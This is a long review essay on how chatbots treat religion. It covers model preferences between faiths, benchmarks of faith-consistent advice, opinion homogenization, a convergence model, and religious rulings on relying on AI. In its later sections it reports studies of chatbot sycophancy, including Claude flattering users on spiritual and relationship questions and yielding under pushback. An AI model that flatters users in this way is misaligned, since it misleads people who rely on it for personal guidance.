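The interaction is large because models disagree about particular religions. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured Buddhism, while GPT 5.4, Grok 4.20 and two others disfavoured it. These preferences roughly cancel out, so Buddhism looks evenly treated on average. "Everything else" includes chance and anything specific to one pair of religions.

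An average across 20 models also differs from what most chatbot users would read. GPT had about 77 percent of the chatbot market, according to figures the researchers cite, but only three of the 20 models were versions of GPT.

### What the asymmetry can prove

The preferences persisted when the researchers repeated and reworded the questions, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. However, the rewording test covered only three models and four religions. A persistent preference can still be reasonable. When a Protestant asked about becoming a Jehovah's Witness, GPT 5.4 warned of pressure to conform and of shunning, as a careful human adviser might. But the Witnesses shun people who leave, so a consistent adviser would also warn a Witness who wanted to become a Protestant. The scores don't show whether the models gave that warning.

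Applying a standard to one religion but not another would be better evidence of bias than uneven scores. Grok 4.20 told the Catholic to deepen his Catholic practice while he studied Buddhism, but it did not tell the Buddhist to deepen his Buddhist practice. Researchers could check systematically whether a model gives the same reason in both directions when that reason applies to both.

The arithmetic can also make a model seem to favour religions it treats neutrally. Each answer counts once towards joining one religion and once towards leaving another, so a model's preferences across all 14 religions must add up to zero. Suppose a model gives 2 to every conversion to the Jehovah's Witnesses, 6 to every conversion away from them and 4 to everything else. The average score for joining minus the average for leaving is −4 for the Witnesses and about +0.3 for each of the other 13 religions. Part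 of the advantage every model gave Catholicism could have arisen this way, but the effect cannot explain why Catholicism ranked above the rest.

The scoring has weaknesses too. GPT 5.4 graded its own answers along with those of other models, and its instructions described the task as detecting bias. It also scored Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers about 0.8 points higher than people did. The researchers say this is because GPT 5.4 judged answers about combining two faiths to be less encouraging than people did, but that would have lowered its scores.

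### Religion left out of everyday advice

Most people who ask a chatbot about grief or marriage do not mention religion. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (Wingate, Carty and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models bring it up. Its AllFaith benchmark contains 150 questions on subjects such as forgiveness, addiction and honesty, mostly from real conversations with ChatGPT. An answer got full credit for mentioning any religion, religious leader or religious practice, including meditation. The average score across 27 models was 0.084, meaning about one answer in 12 mentioned religion.

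To find out what people expect, the researchers asked 1,125 American adults to rate ten questions each from a set of 343. On average, people thought an answer would "maybe" refer to religion. Their ratings correlated only weakly (0.26) with what the models did.

The models' answers clearly leave out religion, but the gap between those answers and people's expectations is probably smaller than the benchmark implies. The researchers kept only the 150 questions on which people and models differed most, including "How old is the universe?" They also asked people to imagine a conversation between two ordinary people, and someone who expects an aunt to mention prayer might still be annoyed if software did.

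It is also unclear on which subjects the models mention religion least. Wingate and colleagues conclude that models mention it more readily in abstract questions about death and meaning than in practical ones about grief and marriage. But in one passage of their results, grief scores higher, and questions about worldview and ethics score lower.

### Advice judged by the user's own tradition

*FaithfulBench* (Kadous, Olsen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model's advice fits the user's religion, since advice can mention a priest without being Catholic. It put 555 dilemmas from eight traditions, one of them secular philosophy, to five models. Each model received either no information about the user's faith, one line saying that the user practised it, or a one-page guide to giving advice in that tradition. The imaginary user then pushed for a different answer. Two models, one of them also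 among the five tested, graded the conversations from −1 (against the tradition) to +1 (what a wise companion from that tradition would endorse).

| Traditions | No information | One line | One-page guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buddhism, Taoism, secular philosophy | +0.45 | Not compared here | +0.85 |
| Eastern Christianity, Judaism, Protestantism | +0.10 | +0.55 | +0.84 |
| Catholicism, Sunni Islam | −0.03 | +0.40 | +0.71 |

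Kadous and colleagues attribute the low scores to a "secular therapeutic default", in which a model treats religious rulings as options and guilt as a feeling to relieve. In one dilemma, a Muslim's weekly meeting clashed with Friday congregational prayer. The answer from a model called Inkling correctly described the prayer as an obligation, but added, "Only you can decide". The model did not claim authority over whether he should attend, but a user who accepted its answer would still have deferred to it on the larger question of whether religious duties bind people who would rather not follow them.

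Language models did all the grading, and religious experts reviewed samples from only three of the eight sets of dilemmas. Advice can also fit a tradition and still be bad. Even so, the improvement from a single line suggests that the models could often give religious advice but did not do so by default. *When AI Is Your Pastor* (Chao, 2026) also found that structured instructions improved the answers of all 14 models it tested on 120 Christian scenarios.

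A guide can obscure differences within a religion, however. Kadous and colleagues first tried to cover six Protestant families with one guide. With it, the models averaged +0.79 on Lutheran dilemmas but only +0.32 on Methodist ones. The researchers then abandoned that set and had a model answer 50 pastoral questions using the texts of seven Protestant traditions. The practical advice was the same for 78 percent of the questions and differed in substance for 16 percent, including some about oaths and the use of force. The final Protestant test uses only questions on which the traditions agree, so a chatbot could do well on it and still give Methodists Lutheran answers where the two traditions differ.

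Another obstacle to preserving differences is that models often get Islamic law wrong in tests. Users can hardly learn how the schools of law differ from a model that misstates their rulings. *Sacred or Synthetic?* (2025) tested rulings from the four main Sunni schools and found that accuracy varied by school and that every model did worse in Arabic than in English. Kadous and Olsen cite a test covering seven schools in which the best model was right only 68 percent of the time.

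### Whose values the answers resemble

The therapeutic default is closer to the values of some countries than others. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which Tao and colleagues compared five GPT models' answers with survey answers from people around the world. The models' answers most resembled those from English-speaking and Protestant European countries, where people tend to put self-expression and secular reasoning ahead of tradition.

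*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) found that most models gave more weight than American adults did to the values that liberals emphasize and less to those that conservatives emphasize. The gap was larger for more capable models, though the samples of questions and answers were small.

In these studies, models differ in the values they express. The moral foundations study found consistent differences between companies' models, and Wingate and colleagues cite a study of 19 models whose ideology varied with where their makers were based. In *One Model, Many Morals* (2025), models also reached different moral judgments in different languages, but they reasoned in broadly similar ways, often by weighing outcomes.

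### Whether models answer alike

The best-known evidence of similarity between models comes from secular requests, such as writing a metaphor about time. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests. The researchers used software to turn each answer into a list of numbers and measured how similar the lists were, with 1 meaning identical. Answers from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. Average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

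These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how similar answers normally are. Jiang and colleagues gave the similarity of answers to unrelated requests (0.1 to 0.2) as a reference, but acknowledged that the comparison was not matched. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) instead compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas. Between 20 and 32 percent of those pairs also scored above 0.8, so a high score often means only that two texts answer the same question. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so answering the same question does not explain all of the similarity.

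A simpler count also suggests that different models give similar answers. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 models, and 80.5 percent compared it to a river. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, and they collected no human answers for comparison. They also found that changing the prompt reliably made answers more varied.

Models are similar in that few mention religion when asked about everyday problems, but they differ considerably when a user asks about changing faith. For example, a widow who asks how to cope may get no suggestion of prayer from any popular assistant. But GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro lean in opposite directions on joining or leaving Buddhism.

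### Whether users' views follow

Experiments have repeatedly found that AI advice can change people's moral judgments, at least briefly, but they have not tested whether a model's ordinary answers draw believers towards its default values. The closest evidence comes from Teng and colleagues, who secretly instructed a chatbot to persuade people. Among those it nudged towards leniency, the average immorality rating for an act moved about a fifth of the way to 5, the midpoint of the scale.

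However, those people's ratings became more spread out. Their standard deviation rose from 0.69 to 1.01 because some people moved much further than others. The researchers had selected ratings that began above 5, so some widening was likely anyway. Still, an average can move towards a chatbot's position without views becoming less varied.

Writing with AI may make people's stated opinions more neutral. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness and let 55 of them, chosen at random, use AI. They reported that extensive use led to nearly 70 percent more essays that took neither side. But participants chose how much to use the AI, and people without a firm opinion may have relied on it more. The AI also wrote much of the heavy users' text, so their essays may not show what they believed.

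Abdulhai and colleagues then had three models edit 86 essays that students wrote about self-driving cars in 2021. People's own revisions had changed the essays slightly and in various directions, whereas all three models changed them a lot, and in the same direction. An AI that edits messages could therefore affect opinion without advising anyone. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) models this possibility by treating AI as a biased filter on the opinions people exchange. For example, if every pastor in a town used the same assistant to polish sermons, their congregations might hear more similar views.

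### Whether variety has fallen

AI can make a group's writing more alike. In an experiment by Doshi and Hauser, access to AI-generated ideas improved individual short stories but made the stories more similar. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, reanalysed 293 of the stories using three language encoders, which turn text into numbers, and the effect held with all three. Variety also fell in experiments on essays and brainstorming, according to *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026). That paper also describes a study of 880,000 texts in which AI made the writing more uniform but left the core content the same.

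The content is what matters for religion, since two sermons could use the same polished phrases and still disagree about divorce. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) cites work arguing that AI can also increase diversity, depending on how people deploy it.

Evidence that whole communities have become more alike since ChatGPT is much weaker. An earlier study by Liu of two political forums on Reddit concluded that conservatives' comments became more alike after late 2022. Liu and Shu find that comment length mainly explains this result, because the encoder gave longer comments higher similarity scores regardless of content. When they cut the same comments to different lengths, the increase in similarity from 10 words to 150 was eight times the reported effect. They also replaced every comment with a random one of similar length, which removed any real change in opinion, and still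 reproduced 81 percent of the difference between conservatives and liberals.

The same problem appeared on two technical sites in Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. Answers there grew longer after ChatGPT's release, and the added length accounted for the whole apparent increase in their similarity. With better measures, Liu and Shu found that conservatives and liberals on Reddit grew more alike between 2019 and 2022, but that this trend stopped before ChatGPT's release. They reviewed 12 studies of change over time and could not confirm that any had adjusted its similarity measure for length.

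None of these studies measured religious belief or moral opinion directly. A better test would be to survey the same people every year on questions such as divorce, lending and the care of parents, and record which chatbots they use. Researchers could then compare how the variety of opinions changes among users and non-users.

### How quickly views could converge

Repeated advice could make people's views less varied. Suppose three people rate from 0 to 100 how strong a duty they have to take an ailing parent into their home, and they answer 30, 50 and 90. If a chatbot gives each of them an answer equivalent to 60, and each moves a fifth of the way towards it, the new ratings are 36, 52 and 84. The range shrinks from 60 points to 48.

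Every gap between two people shrinks to 80 percent of its former size. Variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, therefore falls to 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 percent (here from 622 to 398). In general, if people move a fraction *a* of the way at each consultation, the share of variance left after *n* consultations is:

(1 − *a*)²ⁿ

After five consultations, the variance falls to 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent, of its original value, and the standard deviation falls to about a third. These figures are the same whatever answer the chatbot gives everyone, though an answer of 95 leaves the population with a very different average than an answer of 60.

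The result changes greatly under other assumptions. In the table, people still move a fifth of the way towards an answer unless otherwise noted.

| Assumption | Variance left after one consultation | After five |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets the same answer | 64% | 11% |
| Half the people never consult; the shared answer equals the population's average | 82% | 55% |
| Half never consult; the shared answer is two standard deviations from the average | 86% | 101% |
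| Two chatbots answer one standard deviation above and below the average; each person keeps to one | 68% | 56% |
| The same two chatbots, but people pick one at random each time | 68% | 21% |
| Each tradition has a chatbot that gives the tradition's average view | 82% | 55% |
| A sycophantic chatbot answers halfway between the shared answer and the user's view | 81% | 35% |
| A sycophantic chatbot pushes users 5 percent further from the average | 110% | 163% |
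| People drift a fifth of the way back to their original view after each consultation | 71% | 36% |

When only half the population consults a chatbot whose answer is far from the average view, users move towards that answer and away from neighbours who don't consult it. The population divides, and the overall variance in views barely changes. If a chatbot's secular default persuades anyone in a devout town, it could divide members of the same church in this way.

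Competition between models preserves variety only if the models disagree and each user sticks with one. In the example with two chatbots, users who do this gradually form two camps. The variance of their opinions eventually returns to its starting level, but nearly everyone holds one of two opinions. Variance is therefore an incomplete measure of variety, and researchers should also count the distinct views that remain.

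The calculation for separate traditions assumes that half of the original variance lies between them. That half remains, but disagreement within each tradition falls to 11 percent, as it does under one shared chatbot. A Lutheran and a Catholic would still disagree about divorce, but Lutherans would disagree much less with each other. If the chatbots gave purer or stricter answers than the average member would, the traditions would also move apart.

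Sycophancy slows convergence, and can reverse it, because the model's answers follow what each user already believes. If one user thinks he owes his father nothing and another thinks she owes hers everything, both may become more certain. The resulting variety of views doesn't show independent judgment, because each user has deferred to a model that repeated their own opinion.

The last row resembles an older theory of opinion. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026) summarizes several of its models. If people repeatedly average their neighbours' views, they reach consensus. If they stay attached to their first opinion, some disagreement remains, and in the example here the variance never falls below about 31 percent. If they ignore views too far from their own, they can end up in several clusters. Believers who dismiss an answer as secular would fit this third case.

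No one has measured what fraction of the way people move in ordinary use, whether they move again each time, or how quickly they drift back. So the 11 percent figure shows only what would happen if the same answer kept influencing everyone.

### Print, catechisms and broadcast preaching

Religious teaching became more standardized long before AI. Luther's Small Catechism of 1529 gave households the same questions and answers to memorize. Printing also spread the teachings of Luther's rivals, so it helped make each church more uniform while hardening the differences between churches. Chatbots for separate traditions could have the same effect.

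Das and colleagues describe how print, together with colonial scholarship and missionary criticism, also encouraged people to think of religions as based on single authoritative texts and coherent doctrines. Hindu traditions had been far more varied, and some of the Hindus they interviewed now see AI reducing that variety again.

Radio and television preachers came closer to a chatbot's reach, since one person could address millions, but everyone heard the same sermon, so a local minister could answer it the following Sunday. Chatbot conversations are private and differ from user to user, so a minister may not know what his congregation has been reading, and users may not realize that thousands of others received much the same advice. A company can also change a model's answers for everyone overnight, whereas old copies of a catechism stay on people's shelves after a church revises it.

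Chatbots differ from these older forces mainly in how directly they can guide particular decisions. A woman may learn from a catechism to honour her father, but she, her sisters and perhaps her priest still have to work out whether he should move in with her. Families in the same parish can follow the same teaching and decide differently. A chatbot will also answer the question of whether he should move in, so it could standardize choices that printed doctrine and broadcast sermons left to families.

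## Rules and safeguards from religious bodies and developers

A family that asks a chatbot whether an ailing father should move in might once have asked a priest, a rabbi or a mufti. In rulings and speeches, religious authorities have begun to tell believers how far they may follow a chatbot's advice. Most allow AI to find, translate and explain texts, but nearly all say a person must make the final decision. Their reasons differ, and better models would remove only some of their objections.

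### Catholic teaching on judgment, preaching and sacraments

The main Catholic document on AI and human judgment is the Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note from its departments for doctrine and for culture and education. Its central claim is that only a human is "truly a moral agent", someone who decides freely and accepts the consequences. People who follow a machine's results remain "ultimately responsible for the power they have delegated". On this view, a man who leaves his wife because a chatbot told him to is still responsible for that decision. The note also warns against becoming "overly dependent" on AI for decisions.

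The Vatican also objects to machines that pass for people. It calls AI "a tool, not a person" and wants people never to misrepresent it as one. This plainly covers Yang Mun, the Instagram monk whose website describes him as a human teacher. It is less clear whether it covers an openly artificial Jesus like the one in Lucerne, since visitors knew they were talking to an AI. The Vatican also worries that a pupil used to chatbots may come to see her teachers as "mere dispensers of information" and forget that they also guide her moral growth. In a later passage of the note, printed in Inside the Vatican's *Letter #20, 2025, Monday, February 3* (2025), it warns against giving AI "undue worth" and quotes the Book of Wisdom on idols that people make with their own hands.

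Part of this teaching could change as AI improves, because the note's statement that AI "cannot currently replicate moral discernment" is a judgment about present machines. The claim about moral agency does not depend on how well a machine performs.

In his February *Meeting with the Clergy of the Diocese of Rome*, Pope Leo XIV (2026) invited priests to resist the temptation to prepare homilies with AI. One of his reasons was that the brain, like a muscle, weakens without use, which is Vallor's worry about moral deskilling applied to clergy. The other was that a homily shares faith, and "AI will never be able to share the faith". He also said that parishioners want to see the priest's own experience of loving Christ, as Henrich's theory would predict. His invitation is only advice, so a priest who prepares a homily with ChatGPT is not disobeying an order.

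Three months later Leo published his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, a papal letter that carries more weight than a departmental note. Much of it concerns work, war and the power of technology companies. According to Religion News Service's *In his first encyclical, Pope Leo XIV says AI must serve humanity* (2026), Leo also writes that people who leave decisions to machines may come to depend on them too much, look for "ready-made answers" and lose some of their own creativity and judgment. He fears that people who talk to chatbots may lose the desire to seek out other people, a harm that could occur even if every answer were sound.

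Catholic rules on sacraments, which are far older than AI, prevent a machine from administering them. Catholics believe that Christ acts in a sacrament through the person who performs it, and that person must intend to do what the Church does. An unbaptised nurse with that intention can therefore baptise a dying baby, but a loudspeaker playing the right words cannot. Confession and the Eucharist also require a priest, and the Church holds that it can ordain only baptised men. A machine has no intention of its own and cannot be ordained, so even a wise and kind chatbot could not absolve anyone. Its inability to lead a holy life, for example by fasting, is not an obstacle, because a sacrament's validity does not depend on the priest's holiness.

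### Who may issue a fatwa

Egypt's official fatwa body, Dar Al-Ifta, has ruled that using AI is permissible in principle but relying on it to obtain a fatwa is not. It issued the ruling, *Using AI applications to obtain fatwas*, in response to a believer who often asks AI apps for religious rulings and wanted to know whether this is allowed.

Some of the scholars' reasons concern quality. They say the apps follow no sound method, give answers that may be right, wrong or contrary to established rulings, and do not adjust to local custom, on which many rulings depend. The scholars write that no "current applications" match a trained mufti, which leaves open whether a later one might. But they also require a mufti to be a legally accountable Muslim who behaves properly in public and in private, and more training data would not make a program accountable.

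In *Resolving Family Issues*, Egypt's Grand Mufti, Nazir ‘Ayyad, worries most about marriage. A husband might ask a chatbot whether words he shouted in anger have divorced his wife. If it wrongly says they have, he may act on the answer at once. ‘Ayyad points out that the Quran sends a couple in a serious dispute to two arbiters, one from each family. The arbiters can question both spouses, while the chatbot has only what the husband typed.

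‘Ayyad thinks a teenager who puts a religious question to AI is not necessarily doing anything wrong, and that AI can help people find sources, compare scholars' opinions and prepare a question for a mufti. But Ata reports in *Can Muslims use AI to interpret holy Quran?* that ‘Ayyad considers it impermissible to rely solely on AI to interpret the Quran.

A mufti's own use of AI is less controversial. In *Artificial Intelligence*, an opinion article on the website of Jordan's fatwa authority, Sa'eid Farhan (2025) says a mufti may research and draft with AI as he would with reference books, provided he still reads the primary sources. Farhan thinks AI cannot replace the mufti, because it is not accountable, does not understand people's customs and cannot receive the divine help that comes to a God-fearing scholar. He adds that a mufti sometimes has good reason to withhold an answer, and he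 thinks no machine can judge when to do so.

*Can AI Be Used for Islamic Fatwas and Fiqh?* (About Islam, 2025) treats the chain of transmission as the central issue, since a chatbot can quote a saying of the Prophet accurately without having learned it from any scholar.

The International Islamic Fiqh Academy's *Resolution No. 258 (3/26) Artificial Intelligence* (2025) permits AI under six conditions, including a lawful purpose and transparency, but does not mention fatwas. It also recommends a study on whether AI should have legal personality, which may affect later arguments about whether a machine can be held responsible for a ruling.

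### Information and rulings in Jewish law

Orthodox rabbis draw a similar line between information about Jewish law and a ruling on a case. According to an answer on Yeshiva.co, which claims to reflect a broad consensus among rabbis in its communities, people will likely trust future AI on settled law, since they already ask knowledgeable acquaintances such questions. But a question that is new, or that involves conflicting factors or personal sensitivities, needs a ruling.

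*AI Paskening Halacha* explains why rulings are hard to automate. A rabbi has to know the sources, the details of the case and the person asking, including how observant that person is, so rabbis often give different people conflicting answers to the same question. Students also learn their community's tradition by working alongside a rabbi. On this account, a chatbot that gave everyone the same well-sourced answer would get some cases wrong and erase differences that the rabbis intended.

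Theological arguments are less conclusive. One is that God helps a rabbi reach the right conclusion and would not help AI. Jewish Vues' *Is an AI Posek Kosher?* replies that if God gives this help for the questioner's sake, he could give it through a machine. The article also considers whether a ban on non-Jews giving rulings would exclude AI, but its author knows of no text containing such a ban.

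Mosaic's *Can Artificial Intelligence Render Decisions of Jewish Law?* (2023) quotes the writer Gil Student, who cites the biblical command to teach the law. Isaac of Corbeil, a thirteenth-century French rabbi, applied the command to anyone capable of ruling when no one more capable is available. If an AI knew more than any rabbi, someone might argue that rabbis no longer had this duty, though a commandment presumably binds only people.

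In June 2019, the Conservative Jewish movement's law committee approved an opinion by Rabbi Nevins, which he summarizes in *Artificial Intelligence*. He accepts that machines may help people make momentous decisions but insists that a human must remain responsible, especially in matters of life and death. In the CCAR's *Artificial Intelligence and Authorship*, a committee of Reform rabbis tells a colleague who writes with AI that he may take credit for his prompts but has "no right to hide the contribution of the AI program".

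### Protestant, Buddhist and Hindu positions

No central authority can make rules for all Protestants. The Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, passed a resolution on AI in 2023 urging members to "proactively engage and shape" new technologies before these affect their churches, according to CP24's *Tech is turning increasingly to religion* (2026). Southern Baptist congregations govern themselves, so each can decide whether its pastor may preach an AI-written sermon. The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, which most Protestants consider a separate tradition, gives more specific guidance. In its handbook, the church accepts AI as an aid to learning and teaching but says it cannot replace "the gift of divine inspiration" or the work of receiving it.

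No Buddhist or Hindu body appears to have issued a comparable ruling on whether believers may rely on AI. The Jogye Order's precepts for Gabi concern how a robot should behave. According to NUS, the historian Jack Chia notes that Buddhists already use AI to translate scriptures and digitise fragile manuscripts, but he argues that religion also depends on experiences such as grief and repentance, which a robot can only imitate. Chia writes as a scholar, not on behalf of any order. Hindu authority is spread among many temples and teachers. One of these teachers, Swami Sarvapriyananda, expects a guru to have lived the teaching.

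| Ground for keeping authority with people | Who relies on it | What could overcome it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and knowledge of the case | Egypt's Dar Al-Ifta; *AI Paskening Halacha* | Better models, and users who describe their circumstances fully |
| Valid ritual | Catholic Church | A change of doctrine; no technical advance would be enough |
| Chain of learning | About Islam; *AI Paskening Halacha* | Scholars agreeing to treat a machine as a link in the chain |
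| Personal example | Leo XIV; Chia | A machine with convictions and something to lose by them |
| Accountability | Vatican; ‘Ayyad; Nevins | A person who reviews each ruling and answers for it |

### Disclaimers, refusals and referrals

Developers have adopted some of the same limits. The simplest is a disclaimer, such as Shaykh AI's statement that it is not a spiritual authority. Ahmad recommends that Islamic chatbots make clear whether they are offering education or a fatwa. No one appears to have tested whether such notices make believers defer less. The closest evidence suggests they may not, since ChatGPT's advice in the trolley experiment swayed people about as much when they knew its source as when they didn't.

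Some models refuse to act as religious authorities. In *The Robot Rabbi*, Brand asked ChatGPT-5 to be his rabbi and rule on his questions, but it declined and offered to help him with research. ChatGPT also declines to issue fatwas, according to CSIS's *Chat GPMufti*. Catholic Answers similarly removed the title "Father" from its chatbot Justin.

But a chatbot that declines a clerical title can still do much of a cleric's job. A writer for J. Weekly asked one how Jewish law would permit using the only available exit. In nine seconds it produced a 327-word answer with four options, including pressing a button with a knuckle instead of a finger. The last option was to consult a local Orthodox rabbi, but the writer thought people could easily take the answer as final. There is no evidence on whether people follow a chatbot less once it no longer has a clerical title.

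A referral to human clergy, such as Cathy's, helps only if the user follows it. The robots in Mecca make that easier by offering a video call with a scholar, but Ahmad doesn't report how many pilgrims make one. A church that runs a chatbot could measure whether the referral leads more people to contact a priest by showing it to a random half of its users and comparing the two halves.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found that Claude recommends human help with high-stakes questions such as medication doses, but that some users had turned to AI because they could not reach or afford a professional. The Buddhist on Reddit who distrusted the only local group was in much the same position. About 22 percent of people in the study mentioned having sought support elsewhere. The transcripts cannot show how many others had done so without mentioning it, or whom they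 would have asked without Claude.

### Approved answers and training against flattery

Restricting a chatbot to approved answers protects users from invented rulings, but it may not reduce deference. A believer has good reason to trust an official answer to a common question, such as one from Dubai's Virtual Ifta, but may apply it to a case its writers did not have in mind. A chatbot that composes its own answers from approved texts can also misapply a genuine teaching, as Ansari did with the two brothers. No study appears to compare how far people follow restricted and unrestricted religious chatbots.

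CSIS reports that the government dropped Virtual Ifta within two years because it had turned to business uses of AI. Ahmad describes later chatbot services from the Dubai department behind Virtual Ifta and from the UAE Fatwa Council, so officials had evidently not given up on automated answers. He also makes three proposals, which he has not tested: boards of jurists would advise developers, scholars would be able to correct errors, and chatbots would show several legal opinions where scholars disagree.

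The best-measured safeguards are those against sycophancy. Anthropic sampled a million Claude conversations from March and April 2026 and found about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. An automated grader detected sycophancy in 9 percent of these. The rate was 25 percent for relationships and 38 percent for spirituality, the highest of the nine subjects. The company still concentrated on relationships, a much more common subject that accounted for about a third of all the sycophantic conversations.

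Claude flattered users who pushed back twice as often as those who didn't (18 percent versus 9 percent), and people pushed back most often about relationships. Anthropic therefore trained its next models on artificial scenarios with this kind of pressure. To test this, researchers took real conversations in which an older model had flattered someone and had a new model continue them as though it had written the earlier replies. Claude Opus 4.7 flattered users about relationships roughly half as often as Opus 4.6, and it also improved on personal guidance overall.

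The company does not claim that the new training caused the improvement, because much else changed between the models. Another Claude model did the grading, and the transcripts do not show what users did next. Users may also trust a franker adviser more. Better advice would make some previously undue deference reasonable, but people might still depend on the chatbot as much as before and get no more practice at judging for themselves.

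### Asking religious leaders about a model's values

Developers have also begun to ask religious leaders how their models should behave. Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI* reports that about 15 religious thinkers met Anthropic in late March 2026 and discussed Claude's constitution, which sets out the values the company trains the model to have. About a month later, representatives of several faiths met staff from Anthropic and OpenAI in New York for the first "Faith-AI Covenant" roundtable. Its organizers want companies to agree to shared principles, but Rabbi Diana Gerson, who took part, told CP24 that religious communities "see priorities differently".

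Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026) says that the company has consulted people from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups and does not want to tie Claude to any one tradition. In one session, scholars discussed how a mentor can act as an external conscience, which led researchers to give Claude a tool that returned a short reminder of its ethical commitments. Claude tended to use the tool just before consequential actions and misbehaved markedly less in several internal tests. The researchers do not yet know how much of the effect came from the reminder and how much from the pause.

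Those tests measured the model's conduct, not its effect on users. Cosmos Institute's *Raising Claude Forgetting Us* objects that Anthropic has an elaborate theory of how to shape Claude's character but no comparable account of how Claude shapes the people who use it. The essay's author asked Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, whether Claude leaves users better able to think without it. Clark replied that Anthropic had not measured this. He suggested that Claude could prompt people to develop their own views, much as the Socratic proposal recommends, and sometimes send them back to their friends or diaries.

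Participants and critics disagree about what the meetings are for. Brian Patrick Green, a technology ethicist who attended, told Scientific American that the company seemed sincere, though people in his session wondered what anyone would do with the information. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, would judge companies by their conduct and incentives, regardless of their intentions. She also worries that religious language in Silicon Valley gives leaders "more leverage to inspire obedience". If she is right, consultation could increase deference, though no one appears to have tested this. Users who learn that clergy helped shape a chatbot may assume that clergy endorse its answers.

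Leo's encyclical raises the question of who should choose a model's values. He writes that a more moral AI "is not enough if that morality is determined by a ...". Catholic News Service's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* reports that Chris Olah, another Anthropic founder, asked at the encyclical's presentation for "moral voices that the incentives cannot bend". But Anthropic still decides which of those voices to follow.

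OpenAI describes a more modest role for itself in *Our approach to the Model Spec*, explaining that if its models obeyed only the instructions it thought good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". But the company cannot avoid moral choices altogether, because someone still has to decide, or leave to chance, whether a model mentions prayer to a grieving widow.

### The clergy's own interest

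Clergy have an interest in these rules, since a mufti who decides that only a mufti can issue a fatwa is ruling on a competitor. Religious authority was also at stake in earlier disputes over technology. Ahmad notes that the Ottoman authorities resisted the printing press for two centuries, partly because they feared errors in copies of the Quran and partly to protect the prestige of manuscripts. Some religious leaders also want their own institutions to use AI in ways they discourage others from using it. Egypt's Grand Mufti tells families not to mistake an AI's answer for a fatwa, but in Ahram Online's *Religious guidance in the age of artificial intelligence* he calls for using AI in the work of issuing fatwas.

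Self-interest does not explain all the rules, though. The pope asked priests to give up a tool that saves them work, and the Reform committee refused to let a rabbi take credit for what a machine had written. Clergy may also be defending their independence from governments, since a government that controlled the software could influence religious rulings. CSIS reports that the Egyptian state's interest in AI fatwas worsened a dispute with religious leaders over state interference in their work.

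The strongest defence of the clergy's role is that someone must answer for the advice. If a mufti wrongly tells a couple that they are divorced, they know who made the ruling and can ask him to explain or correct it. A couple misled by a chatbot may find that its maker has accepted no responsibility. The mufti's interest in keeping his position does not make this argument wrong.

However, the argument supports less than some clergy want. It calls for a responsible person, and a mufti who drafts a fatwa with AI, as Farhan allows, still takes responsibility for it. It also depends on clergy being accountable, which people whose complaints a church has ignored have reason to doubt. Courts or legislators could make companies pay for harmful advice, but this would not satisfy believers who think a ruling needs a faithful person behind it. A mosque could partly satisfy them by offering a chatbot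 that gives only answers a named scholar has checked, with his telephone number below each one.
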